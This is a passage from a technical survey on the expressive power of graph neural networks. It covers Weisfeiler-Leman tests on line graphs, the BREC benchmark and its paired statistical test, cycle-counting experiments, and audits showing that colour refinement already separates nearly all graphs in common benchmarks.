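Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are trainable matrices, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the weights $\alpha_{ilj}$ depend on $x_{il}$ and $x_{lj}$ and sum to 1 over $l$. Each term combines the two pairs that share vertex $l$, as 2-FWL does. With equal weights, the sum is a PPGN matrix product divided by $n$. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) proves that the Edge Transformer has exactly the power of 3-WL, even without positional encodings. Like PPGNs, the Edge Transformer stores $n^2$ vectors and takes time proportional to $n^3$.

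### Running the tests on edges or rings

Another way to gain expressive power is to run an ordinary WL test on a transformed graph. A September 2026 preprint, *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman*, compares $k$-WL on line graphs with $k$-WL on the original graphs and finds that the result depends on $k$.

For $k=1$ and $k=2$, the line graph is strictly worse than the original graph. For example, a cube has 8 vertices of degree 3. The last pattern in the table of families, which has three vertices with two separate two-step paths between each pair, has three vertices of degree 4 and six of degree 2. Both graphs have 12 edges, and every edge meets four others. Their line graphs are therefore both 4-regular with 12 vertices, so colour refinement cannot separate them, although it separates the original graphs at once.

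For $k=3$ the line graph is strictly better. It separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which the test on the original graphs cannot do. To prove that it loses nothing, let $B$ be the matrix with a row for each vertex, a column for each edge, and a 1 where the vertex is an end of the edge. Then $B^\top B=2I+A_L$, where $A_L$ is the adjacency matrix of the line graph. The stable colours of pairs of edges are compatible with matrix products, and together with this identity they determine the stable colours of pairs of vertices. The theorem covers connected graphs with one exception, the triangle and the star with three leaves, whose line graphs are the same. The proof has been checked in Lean.

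The gain does not amount to a full level, because 3-WL on line graphs is incomparable with 4-WL on the original graphs. Each separates some pair that the other misses. The folklore version stores $m^2$ colours for a graph with $m$ edges. For the molecule with 100 bonds this is 10,000, the same as for 2-FWL on the atoms. A complete graph on 100 vertices would need 24.5 million.

Topological networks pass messages between vertices, edges and larger cells, such as the rings of a molecule. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (Akbari, Souza and Garg, 2026) defines a corresponding hierarchy of tests on $k$-tuples of cells. Each round uses pairs of replacement cells, so for $k\ge2$ the corresponding logic needs $k+2$ variables and a quantifier that counts pairs. With $n$ cells, the test takes time $O(n^{2k+2})$. If the only cells are vertices and edges, the test has exactly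 the same power as $k$-FWL. Any extra power comes from the larger cells, which a separate program has to find first.

### Counting the cost of precomputed features

Cui and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. The expressive power claimed for a network can come from precomputed features that take a lot of computation, so that computation has to count as well. In the extreme case, preprocessing labels each vertex with the number of its graph's isomorphism class. Even a network without layers then separates all non-isomorphic graphs, but only because the preprocessing has already solved the isomorphism problem.

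Some proposals come close to this. Papp and Wattenhofer analyse networks that label each vertex with the isomorphism class of its neighbourhood up to some radius. They treat the idea mainly as a theoretical tool, because the preprocessing must solve smaller isomorphism problems unless the graph is very sparse. *Equivariant Polynomials for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds exactly the pattern counts that a given network cannot compute, and acknowledges that the computation needed to prepare them must be included in the total.

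The objection does not apply to local 2-WL networks, PPGNs or the Edge Transformer, which start from the adjacency matrix and the labels, so their layers do all the computation. Precomputed features are calculated once per graph, whereas layers run on every pass over the training data. Finding all eigenvectors for a Laplacian encoding takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, about as many as one matrix product in a PPGN. A transformer with this encoding can therefore take less compute to train than a PPGN, but its preprocessing time grows faster with graph size than the time for message passing. A fair comparison includes the computation for both the encoding and all the layers that use it.

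## Tests on constructed graphs

Proofs of expressive power guarantee only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training reaches them, researchers run networks on graphs chosen because low WL levels cannot separate them. A trained network that separates such a pair clearly has the power to do so. If it fails, either no weights would have worked or training missed the right ones, and a comparison with the matching WL test can help to decide which. Neither outcome indicates how often such pairs occur in molecules or social networks. (As before, 3-WL has the power of 2-FWL, and 4-WL that of 3-FWL.)

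### Three early test sets

Most studies before 2023 used one or more of three small collections:

- *Circular skip-link graphs.* Each graph is a ring of 41 vertices in which every vertex is also adjacent to the two vertices a fixed number of steps away. Ten step lengths give ten graphs, each in 15 numberings, and the network must name the step length.
- *EXP.* Each of its 1,200 graphs combines a core, which decides the graph's class, with an unrelated planar part that serves as noise. There are only three essentially different pairs of cores.
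- *SR25.* It contains 15 strongly regular graphs on 25 vertices with the same parameters, and the network must give each its own class.

Colour refinement fails on all three, but almost every stronger network scores close to 100% on the first two. On SR25, a network bounded by 3-WL must produce the same output for all 15 graphs, so it scores 1/15, or 6.7%. Some networks that partly exceed 3-WL score 100%. Each collection contains only one kind of difficulty, so networks tend to pass or fail the whole collection. For example, *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler–Leman* reports that 3-WL on line graphs separates all 105 pairs in SR25, although this method does not have the full power of 4-WL.

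### The 400 pairs of BREC

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) introduced a larger and more varied benchmark called BREC. It has 800 unlabelled graphs with 10 to 198 vertices, arranged in 400 pairs that colour refinement cannot separate. The table shows how many pairs each higher test separates.

| Category | Pairs | 3-WL | 4-WL | 5-WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
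| Basic: irregular graphs on ten vertices | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Extension | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cai-Fürer-Immerman (CFI) | 100 | 60 | 80 | 99 |
| Total | 400 | 270 | 380 | 399 |

Graphs with the 4-vertex condition are strongly regular graphs in which the number of edges among the common neighbours of two vertices also depends only on whether the two are adjacent. In a distance-regular graph, the distance between two vertices determines how many vertices lie at any given pair of distances from them. The Extension pairs cover the range of expressive power between colour refinement and 3-WL, and come from Papp and Wattenhofer's comparison of networks that use higher WL tests, subgraph counts, neighbourhood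 types or marked vertices.

Wang and Zhang found the Basic pairs by running colour refinement on all 11.7 million connected graphs with ten vertices. Only 83,074 of them, or 0.7%, had the same colours as another graph. A BREC score therefore does not estimate how often a network would confuse two graphs in ordinary use.

### Separating real differences from rounding errors

Renumbering a graph's nodes would not change an invariant network's output in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it changes the order of additions, and rounding then alters the last digits. These errors can be as large as the real difference between the outputs for two similar graphs, so Wang and Zhang use a statistical test.

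They train a separate network for each pair, with a loss that pushes the output vectors of the two graphs $G$ and $H$ apart. They then renumber each graph at random $q=32$ times and compute the differences $d_i=f(G_i)-f(H_i)$, which are vectors of 16 numbers. From their mean $\bar d$ and covariance matrix $S$ they compute Hotelling's statistic,

$$T^2=q\,\bar d^{\top}S^{-1}\bar d.$$

If the network cannot separate the graphs, the differences scatter around zero. If the noise is normally distributed, $T^2$ then exceeds 72.34 with a probability of 5%. A control repeats the calculation with renumbered copies of $G$ in place of $H$. A pair counts as separated only if $T^2$ is above 72.34 for the two graphs and below it for the control.

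When any difference above 0.0001 counted as a separation, PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs, but it also "separated" 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. Under the paired test, it separated 233 pairs.

The procedure trains and tests each network on the same two graphs, so it does not require generalisation. Wang and Zhang also report the best of ten random seeds. Their scores therefore reflect what training can achieve under favourable conditions rather than its usual results.

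Training a network for every pair also takes a lot of computation. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) tests its network on only the first 260 pairs, and the network separates 56 of them. This score is not comparable with a score on all 400 pairs.

### Scores and theoretical ceilings

For most networks, Wang and Zhang also computed an upper bound by replacing the trained functions with injective rules, as in a WL test. The table combines their results with newer ones that Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) collected or produced in *FloydNet*.

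| Network | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 | 83 |
| NGNN | 59 | 48 | 59 | 0 | 166 | 167 |
| GDT | 57 | 50 | 96 | 0 | 203 | – |
| Local 2-WL network | 60 | 50 | 100 | 6 | 216 | 267 |
| ESAN | 58 | 48 | 100 | 15 | 221 | 232 |
| SUN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 13 | 223 | 232 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 | 270 |
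| PPGT | 60 | 50 | 100 | 24 | 234 | – |
| SSWL_P | 60 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 | 262 |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 | 270 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 | 291 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 | 301 |
| 3-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 | 399 |

NGNN, ESAN, SUN and SSWL_P are subgraph networks, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues proved that SSWL_P is the strongest design of its kind. The four networks' scores follow the theoretical order of expressive power. *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tests this order on a new network that is, in theory, more expressive than NGNN and less expressive than ESAN, and its score falls between theirs.

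KP-GNN and I²-GNN score higher than 3-WL on regular graphs. KP-GNN takes into account the edges between vertices at the same distance from a centre, and I²-GNN marks a vertex and one of its neighbours in each copy of the graph. I²-GNN's score of 281 may be too low, because it was too slow for Wang and Zhang to run on 60 of the hardest pairs, and those pairs count as failures.

Three of the networks are transformers that operate on single vertices. Graphormer uses shortest-path distances and does poorly on graphs whose vertices all lie close together. GDT uses encodings based on random walks and separates no CFI pairs. PPGT, from *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025), matches PPGN in every category except CFI, where it separates one more pair.

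FloydNet is also a transformer, but it stores a vector $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of vertices. In each layer, every vertex $j$ contributes the vector $V_1R_{ij}+V_2R_{jk}$ to the pair $(i,k)$, with a weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(q_{ik}\cdot(K_1R_{ij}+K_2R_{jk})\big),$$

where $q_{ik}$ depends on $R_{ik}$, and $V_1,V_2,K_1,K_2$ are trainable matrices. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight multiplies a factor for $(i,j)$ by a factor for $(j,k)$. The layer thus combines the two pairs that share $j$, as 2-FWL does. The versions 3-FloydNet and 4-FloydNet store vectors for triples and 4-tuples.

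Yu and colleagues prove that these networks cannot exceed 2-FWL, 3-FWL and 4-FWL respectively, but not that they always match them. On BREC, each version separated exactly the same pairs as its WL test. However, the attention weights sum to 1, so a layer computes an average and may miss a difference in number if the proportions are equal. Tests on BREC cannot detect this weakness, because colour refinement cannot separate the graphs in any BREC pair. The two graphs therefore have the same number of vertices, so equal proportions mean equal numbers.

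4-FloydNet separates all but one pair in BREC, so the benchmark can no longer rank networks at that level, though it can still rank those that need less computation. For example, adding KP-GNN's precomputed features to the ordinary FloydNet raises the score from 270 to 326. Similarly, *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adds counts of small connected patterns to PPGN, which then separates more than twice as many regular pairs.

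### Why trained networks fall short

PPGN separates as many pairs as 3-WL, its theoretical limit, in every category except CFI, where it separates 23 of the 60 pairs that 3-WL separates. FloydNet, which has the same limit, separates all 60, so the shortfall comes from how PPGN computes and trains, probably for several reasons.

3-WL separates more pairs with each round: 193 after one, then 209, 217, 264 and finally 270 after five. The PPGN had five blocks, which should be enough to match this, but it separated 233 pairs, a result between those of 3-WL after three and four rounds. Wang and Zhang found that more layers do not always help, possibly because the vectors of different vertices become too similar.

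With random instead of trained weights, PPGN's score fell from 233 to 212 and that of the local 2-WL network from 216 to 58. But an untrained network based on 3-WL for line graphs separated the same 359 pairs as the test itself.

*Precision.* Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, compare the distance between two inputs with the distance between the network's outputs, averaged over random weights. For common networks based on sums, they guarantee that the average output distance is at least proportional to some power of the input distance, but this guarantee weakens rapidly with depth. If the power is 4 and the constant is 1, inputs 0.01 apart might give outputs only $10^{-8}$ apart. The rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number near 1 can be about six times as large, which could hide the difference.

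*Width.* The PPGN in this experiment used vectors of length 32, but the construction that proves its expressive power needs far longer ones. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) measures the effect of width for message passing on standard graph datasets. In 64-bit arithmetic, the smallest distance between different vectors was always safely above the threshold of $10^{-12}$ and grew moderately with vector length.

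Random sampling also limits how many pairs a network separates. DropGNN runs message passing on copies of the graph with randomly deleted vertices. It separated 177 of the 400 pairs with 100 samples and 260 with 1,200, and ran out of memory with 1,600. OSAN, which deleted edges at random in this test, separated only 148 pairs, although it could in theory separate all 400.

FloydNet differs from PPGN in its update rule, its normalisation and its training, so these experiments do not isolate the causes. They show, however, that two networks with nearly equal ceilings can perform quite differently. SSWL_P and the local 2-WL network have ceilings of 262 and 267, yet SSWL_P separates 38 CFI pairs and the local 2-WL network separates only 6.

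### High scores from precomputed quantities

A method can also score well on BREC with little or no training. *CLEARMIND* (2026) treats each edge as a resistor and computes a fixed list of numbers from the electrical resistances between vertices. The list separates 217 pairs: all the Basic, simple regular and Extension pairs, and 7 CFI pairs. A theorem explains the failures on the other regular pairs. In a distance-regular graph, the resistance between two vertices depends only on their distance and the graph's parameters, so two such graphs with the same parameters have the same list.

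*Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) finds that a collection of classical graph invariants outperforms every graph neural network in its comparison. In *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a single message-passing layer with precomputed distances separates most of the graph pairs that only colour refinement fails to distinguish. Success on these easier pairs is therefore weak evidence that the layers themselves are powerful.

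### Counting cycles

Counting experiments test a more useful ability than separating two graphs, and require one network to work on many graphs. The usual dataset has 5,000 random graphs of several kinds, with 30% for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the networks had the same basic design and roughly equal sizes and training budgets. The table gives these networks' errors in counting cycles, along with those of FloydNet from Yu and colleagues, as mean absolute errors relative to the spread of the true counts.

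| Network | Count | 3-cycles | 4-cycles | 5-cycles | 6-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | whole graph | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.146 |
| Message passing | at each vertex | 0.600 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Subgraph network | whole graph | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Subgraph network | at each vertex | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| Local 2-WL network | whole graph | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
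| Local 2-WL network | at each vertex | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| FloydNet | whole graph | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| FloydNet | at each vertex | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In theory, the subgraph network can count the cycles through a vertex only up to length 4, and its error does jump beyond that length, from 0.005 for 4-cycles to 0.092 for 5-cycles. When it counts cycles in the whole graph, the limit is length 7, and there is no such jump. The local 2-WL network can count all these cycles at each vertex, and its errors remain small.

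A small error does not prove that a network can count a pattern. Message passing cannot determine the number of 6-cycles, yet its error of 0.146 is much better than a guess, presumably because graphs with more edges tend to have more cycles. Wang and Zhang object to counting experiments because a network may learn a property that merely correlates with the count.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on homomorphism counts give an even clearer example. In theory, the local 2-WL network cannot determine two of the eight counts, yet its errors on these were 0.010 and 0.008, compared with 0.003 to 0.008 on the other six. The local 2-FWL network can determine all eight, but its error on one of those two was also 0.008. Graphs that would show the difference between the networks are probably too rare in the dataset to affect the average error.

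Conversely, a network that can determine a count in theory may learn it only approximately. According to *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (2025), rounding gives exact counts when the error is below 0.001. The subgraph and local networks in the table do not reach this accuracy even on triangles, which they can count in theory.

### Logical properties and larger graphs

*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks can recognise 16 properties of directed graphs, such as being a function (every vertex has exactly one outgoing edge), being connex (any two vertices have an edge between them in at least one direction) and being a total order. The paper states each property in the specification language Alloy. Alloy's analyser turns the property into a logical formula and uses a solver to generate graphs that satisfy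 or violate it.

Each property has a base size, the largest number of vertices at which every graph satisfying it could be listed. This ranges from 5 for the simplest properties to 20 for equivalence relations. The generated graphs have up to ten more vertices than the base size. In half of the 352 datasets, the violating graphs are random. In the other half, each violating graph differs from a satisfying one by one or two edges. Every dataset has at least 10,000 graphs, half of which satisfy the property, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

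Che and colleagues compare nine readouts, which are ways to combine the vertex vectors into one vector for the graph. The rest of the network stays the same, with five message-passing layers and the number of cycles at each vertex as an extra input. They train on graphs of the base size and test on the larger graphs. They score each readout by its accuracy, giving more weight to larger graphs.

| Training violations | Test violations | Typical result |
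|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | high for most properties, often near 1 |
| One or two edges changed | One or two edges changed | from about 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on the property |
| Random | One or two edges changed | near 0.5 for many properties |

The high scores in the first row may reflect an easy task. A ten-vertex graph in which each vertex has one outgoing edge has 10 edges, while a uniformly random directed graph of that size, with self-loops allowed, has about 50. A network can tell the two kinds apart by the number of edges alone.

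The second and third rows use the same test graphs and networks, so any difference between them comes from the training data. On the "function" group of properties, readouts that did well when trained on near misses scored only about 0.5 when trained on random violations. Suitable weights exist in these cases, but training on easy examples does not find them. A more powerful architecture would not necessarily fix this.

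Even after training on near misses, every readout scored about 0.5 on connex and on total orders, and the best score for transitivity was about 0.65. The network may lack the expressive power to detect these properties, or training may have failed to find the right weights. The study does not compare the network with a WL test that could show which explanation is correct.

No readout was best for every property. Averaged over all tests, the nine readouts scored between 3% below and 4% above the mean, and soft attention, which learns how much weight to give each vertex, scored highest. When both training and test violations were random, accuracy mostly stayed high as the graphs grew. When both were near misses, accuracy was often high on graphs just above the base size but fell sharply on larger ones.

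## Results on real data: benchmarks, audits and surveys

Early experiments suggested that networks make better predictions about molecules if they can separate graphs that colour refinement cannot. In later experiments, the input data, tuning and scoring method often affected the results more than the level of the hierarchy did. Graphs that colour refinement cannot separate are easy to build, but audits found that it already separates nearly all the graphs in the datasets.

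### Early gains on QM9

QM9 contains 133,385 small organic molecules, and the task is to predict twelve quantities obtained from quantum-chemical calculations, such as energy and heat capacity. Morris and colleagues compared a message-passing network with three hierarchical networks, which add vectors for pairs of atoms, for triples, or for both. Taking the best of the three for each quantity, they report that the mean absolute error fell by 54.45% on average. The 1-2-3-GNN alone, which uses both pairs and triples, lowered it by about 53%.

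The table shows seven of the twelve quantities, with later results for PPGN, the network built on matrix products.

| Quantity | Message passing | 1-2-3-GNN | PPGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.093 |
| Polarisability | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.318 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | 0.00321 | 0.00337 | 0.00174 |
| Spatial extent | 34.1 | 22.9 | 3.78 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.00124 | 0.00019 | 0.00040 |
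| Internal energy at absolute zero | 2.32 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Heat capacity | 0.27 | 0.094 | 0.144 |

The gains from the hierarchical networks are uneven. The error fell by 95% to 99% on four closely related quantities (two internal energies, the enthalpy and the free energy). The average gain on the other quantities is 33%, and the errors for orbital energies hardly changed.

The extra vectors also added parameters, but Morris and colleagues found that adding layers to the message-passing network until it had as many parameters did not help. The readout may explain part of the gain on the four energies. A molecule's total energy depends heavily on its number of atoms, $n$, but these networks averaged their final vectors, and an average over atoms does not directly give $n$. A network that also averages over pairs can recover it, because the average degree divided by the share of pairs with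 a bond is $n-1$.

A later experiment supports this explanation. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* trained boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, on QM9. Given only the summed features of the atoms and bonds, the trees had errors of 0.76 to 0.92 eV on the four energies. Adding information about how the atoms connect made these predictions worse. The numbers of atoms and bonds of each kind therefore predict these energies fairly well, and counting them requires no separating power beyond colour refinement.

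PPGN had lower errors than the 1-2-3-GNN on nine of the twelve quantities when each quantity had its own network, but on only five when one network predicted all twelve. PPGN also received more information, because its input included the distance between every two atoms, while Morris and colleagues supplied distances only for bonded atoms. Its advantage is largest for the dipole moment and the spatial extent, which both depend on a molecule's three-dimensional shape. The comparison therefore does not isolate how much of the advantage comes from matrix products.

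The choice of baseline can make an even larger difference on QM9. Homomorphism counts clearly improved on GNN-FiLM, an older message-passing network. But errors differ by a factor of about 100 when the comparison includes EquiformerV2, a transformer that uses the atoms' positions in space.

### Small gains in graph classification

The other early experiments used small collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, in which each graph belongs to one of a few classes. The table gives accuracies in percent. The two kernels feed colour counts to a standard classifier, and GIN is the message-passing network of Xu and colleagues.

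| Dataset | Message passing | 1-2-3-GNN | 1-WL kernel | 3-WL kernel | GIN | PPGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.2 | 86.1 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| NCI1 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| PROTEINS | 72.2 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 71.2 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 47.7 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

The 1-2-3-GNN beat the plain message-passing network by two to four points on all seven datasets that Morris and colleagues tried. But GIN scored higher than the 1-2-3-GNN on all five datasets in the table, even though it can separate no more graphs than colour refinement can.

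Comparing the kernels is cleaner, because the classifier stays the same and only the colours change. Over the seven datasets, the 3-WL kernel did better than the 1-WL kernel on four, worse on two and equally well on one. On NCI1, the 1-WL kernel scored seven points higher than the 1-2-3-GNN, so the network's accuracy there cannot have depended mainly on its separating power.

The best of three PPGN versions for each dataset was about one percentage point more accurate than GIN on the first three datasets and about two points less accurate on the others. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so one point there is about two molecules, and PPGN's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across test folds.

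GIN and PPGN also benefited from a lenient scoring method, which takes the best accuracy averaged over ten test folds, so the test data influence which result is reported. In 2020, Errica and colleagues retested GIN with a stricter protocol. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.3% on PROTEINS, from 75.1% to 71.2% on IMDB-BINARY, and from 80.2% to 75.6% on COLLAB, a collection of collaboration networks. These drops are larger than any gap between GIN and PPGN in the table. On PROTEINS, a baseline that ignored the edges reached 75.8%, more than any of the five graph networks in the same study.

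### Tuned baselines

More recent networks are often transformers, which also differ from older networks in their positional encodings, size and training. Tuning the older networks has removed some of the transformers' reported advantages. In 2024, Tönshoff and colleagues found that the lead of transformers on several datasets of the Long Range Graph Benchmark disappears after basic tuning. According to *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026), Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that tuned message-passing networks match transformers on PATTERN and CLUSTER, two synthetic vertex-classification tasks.

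The task in one of those datasets is to predict the functions of peptides, which have 151 atoms on average. The message-passing baselines published with the benchmark in 2022 reached an average precision of 0.55 to 0.61. Boosted trees reach 0.66 from the summed features of atoms and bonds, without message passing. Since such a simple method does much better than the published baselines, beating them was weak evidence for a more powerful architecture.

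*Measuring Structure* applies this kind of check to 26 datasets. Its trees receive one of several descriptions of each graph:

- the summed features of vertices and edges;
- the same features after several rounds of adding up neighbours' values, a form of message passing without training;
- the second description with a small set of graph invariants (four for most datasets);
- the second description with all of the more than thirty invariants that the study could compute.

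| Dataset and measure | Sums | With neighbours | Plus small set | Plus all invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC, error | 0.618 | 0.525 | 0.516 | 0.445 |
| PCQM4Mv2, error | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Peptide functions, average precision | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.687 |
| BACE, area under the curve | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.824 |
| NCI1, accuracy | 69.7% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| COLLAB, accuracy | 58.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 79.9% |

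The second description cannot separate more graphs than colour refinement, yet it gives the largest gain on most of these datasets. The invariants cut the error on ZINC by another 15%, but do not improve results on PCQM4Mv2, which has 3.6 million molecules. On BACE, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, the plain sums do about as well as anything else.

The small and full sets of invariants each separate 292 of the 400 pairs in the BREC benchmark, but on ZINC the small set gives only about a ninth of the full set's improvement. Two sets of invariants can therefore separate equally many pairs of constructed graphs and still lead to quite different accuracy on molecules. The extra invariants help because of the particular properties they measure, although *Measuring Structure* cautions against attributing the gains directly to better use of graph structure.

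A result on one molecular dataset may not carry over to another. Using only the invariants, a classifier can distinguish molecules in BACE from those in four other datasets with 86% to 89% accuracy, even when the molecules are matched for number of atoms, number of bonds and spread of degrees. For two other datasets, HIV and PCBA, the accuracy is only 58%.

In a 2025 position paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues warned that graph learning will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. Morris, Frasca and Müller, who co-wrote the paper, designed several of the more powerful networks.

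### What the extra power costs

Computing all the invariants for an average molecule in PCQM4Mv2 takes 84 milliseconds on one processor core, including 76 milliseconds for homomorphism counts of small patterns. The whole dataset would take about 84 hours, although the work is easy to divide among many cores. The graphs in COLLAB have only 75 vertices on average but about 2,500 edges. Each takes 35 seconds even without the homomorphism counts, which were not feasible to compute.

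After this one-time calculation, the trees train quickly and can be tuned for 150 rounds in the time that GIN needs for at most one. This gives simple methods a practical advantage in comparisons, because researchers have time to tune them thoroughly.

More powerful networks are even slower to tune. On ZINC, the local 2-WL network of Morris, Rattan and Mutzel took about five times as long as message passing, so several times as many settings can be tried for message passing in the same amount of time.

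### What colour refinement already identifies

In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) examined whether the limits of colour refinement can matter on eleven commonly used graph collections. Zopf first removed graphs that have an isomorphic copy in the same collection, since no test could distinguish a graph from its copy, and then counted the remaining graphs that colour refinement distinguishes from every other graph.

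Zopf also computed the highest accuracy a classifier can reach using only the colours. Graphs with the same colour counts must receive the same prediction, so the best classifier predicts the most common class in each such group. The table shows this maximum after three rounds, with the original vertex labels and with the same label on every vertex.

| Dataset | Graphs | Without an isomorphic copy | Of these, identified after 1 round | After 3 rounds | Ceiling with labels | Ceiling without labels |
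|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 87% | 32.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 96.8% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 97% | 94.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 78% | 100% | 100% | – | 98.0% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 42% | 100% | 100% | – | 88.6% |
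| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 19% | 100% | 100% | – | 63.3% |

In eight of the eleven collections, one round identifies every graph that has no isomorphic copy. Vertex labels help most in the first round. Without them, the ceiling on NCI1 is 85.2% after one round but 99.2% after two.

The ceilings for the two IMDB collections are low because many of their graphs are isomorphic but belong to different classes, so a deterministic network at any level of the hierarchy must misclassify some of them. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in an audit of nine benchmarks in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*. On all nine, the ceiling was the same for colour refinement as for a perfect isomorphism test, so higher levels of the hierarchy could not raise it.

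On MUTAG, Subramonian and colleagues found 164 molecules without an isomorphic copy. Colour refinement identifies 158 of them after three rounds, which matches Zopf's 96.3%. They also included three citation networks, where the task is to classify vertices. There, one round of colour refinement separated all the vertices that any isomorphism test could separate. *Learning the Neighborhood* (2025) cites a newer study by Pellizzoni and colleagues with a similar result for molecules, but notes that expressive power may matter more in other fields.

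Zopf concludes that the limits of colour refinement do not restrict message-passing networks in practice, and that if more powerful networks generalise better, the cause is probably not their greater expressive power. Zopf does not claim that message passing is good enough, since a network that can fit its training data may still fail on new graphs.

Networks weaker than colour refinement do fit these datasets less well. When Zopf trained one-layer networks to fit whole collections, GAT, which takes weighted averages of neighbours' vectors, reached only 51% on IMDB-BINARY, which has two classes. The vertices in this dataset have no labels, so they presumably all started with the same vector, which averaging leaves unchanged. GIN, which sums the neighbours' vectors instead, reached 73.7%. A small network that received the colour counts directly reached 88.6%, the maximum those counts allow.

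### Identifying a graph and computing something about it

Zopf's ceiling accounts for only one cause of error, which is that the network cannot distinguish some graphs of different classes. If every graph in a collection has its own colour counts, the ceiling is 100% even if the classes were assigned at random. A lookup table listing the correct class of each graph would reach that ceiling but would be useless for new graphs. A useful network has to compute some property that also predicts the class of new molecules.

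The number of rings of a given size is such a property, and two molecules with the formula C₁₀H₁₈ show how an audit can miss it. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered carbon rings joined by a bond. In both molecules, two bonded carbon atoms each have three carbon neighbours, four other carbon atoms are next to one of these two, and the remaining four are one step further away. The hydrogen atoms also match. Colour refinement therefore cannot separate the molecules, so a message-passing network must output the same number of six-membered rings for both, although decalin has two and bicyclopentyl has none.

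Colour refinement cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, but this does not lower the share of identified molecules or the ceiling if a dataset contains decalin and not bicyclopentyl. Colour refinement can therefore identify every molecule in a dataset even though message passing cannot count rings in general. Some message-passing network gives the right ring counts on such a dataset, but training would have to find a substitute for actually counting rings, and that substitute may fail on new molecules.

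Zhang and colleagues' cycle-counting experiments on random graphs show that this problem occurs. Their message-passing network counted triangles poorly. Since colour refinement identifies almost all uniformly random graphs, the network probably failed even on many graphs that it could in principle tell apart.

The solubility score that networks predict on ZINC includes a penalty for rings with more than six atoms. A network that can compute ring sizes may therefore have an advantage even if colour refinement already separates nearly all of the dataset's molecules. Zopf's inference that better results must come from something other than expressive power holds only if expressive power means the ability to separate the graphs in the dataset.

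The COLLAB results are harder to interpret. Colour refinement identifies every graph in the dataset that has no isomorphic copy there, yet a message-passing network with added counts of small patterns reached 85.5%, compared with 80.2% for GIN. The counts may be useful features for this task, but a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide message-passing network reached 83.6% without them. More than half of the improvement is therefore possible without added separating power.

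Subramonian and colleagues also argue that telling graphs apart gives little information about their labels. They compared how the graphs group by isomorphism with how they group by label, using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings agree no better than chance. The scores were close to 0, but on some datasets they had to be. If no two graphs are isomorphic, the score is 0 whatever the labels are, and REDDIT-BINARY has 1,998 isomorphism classes for its 2,000 graphs.

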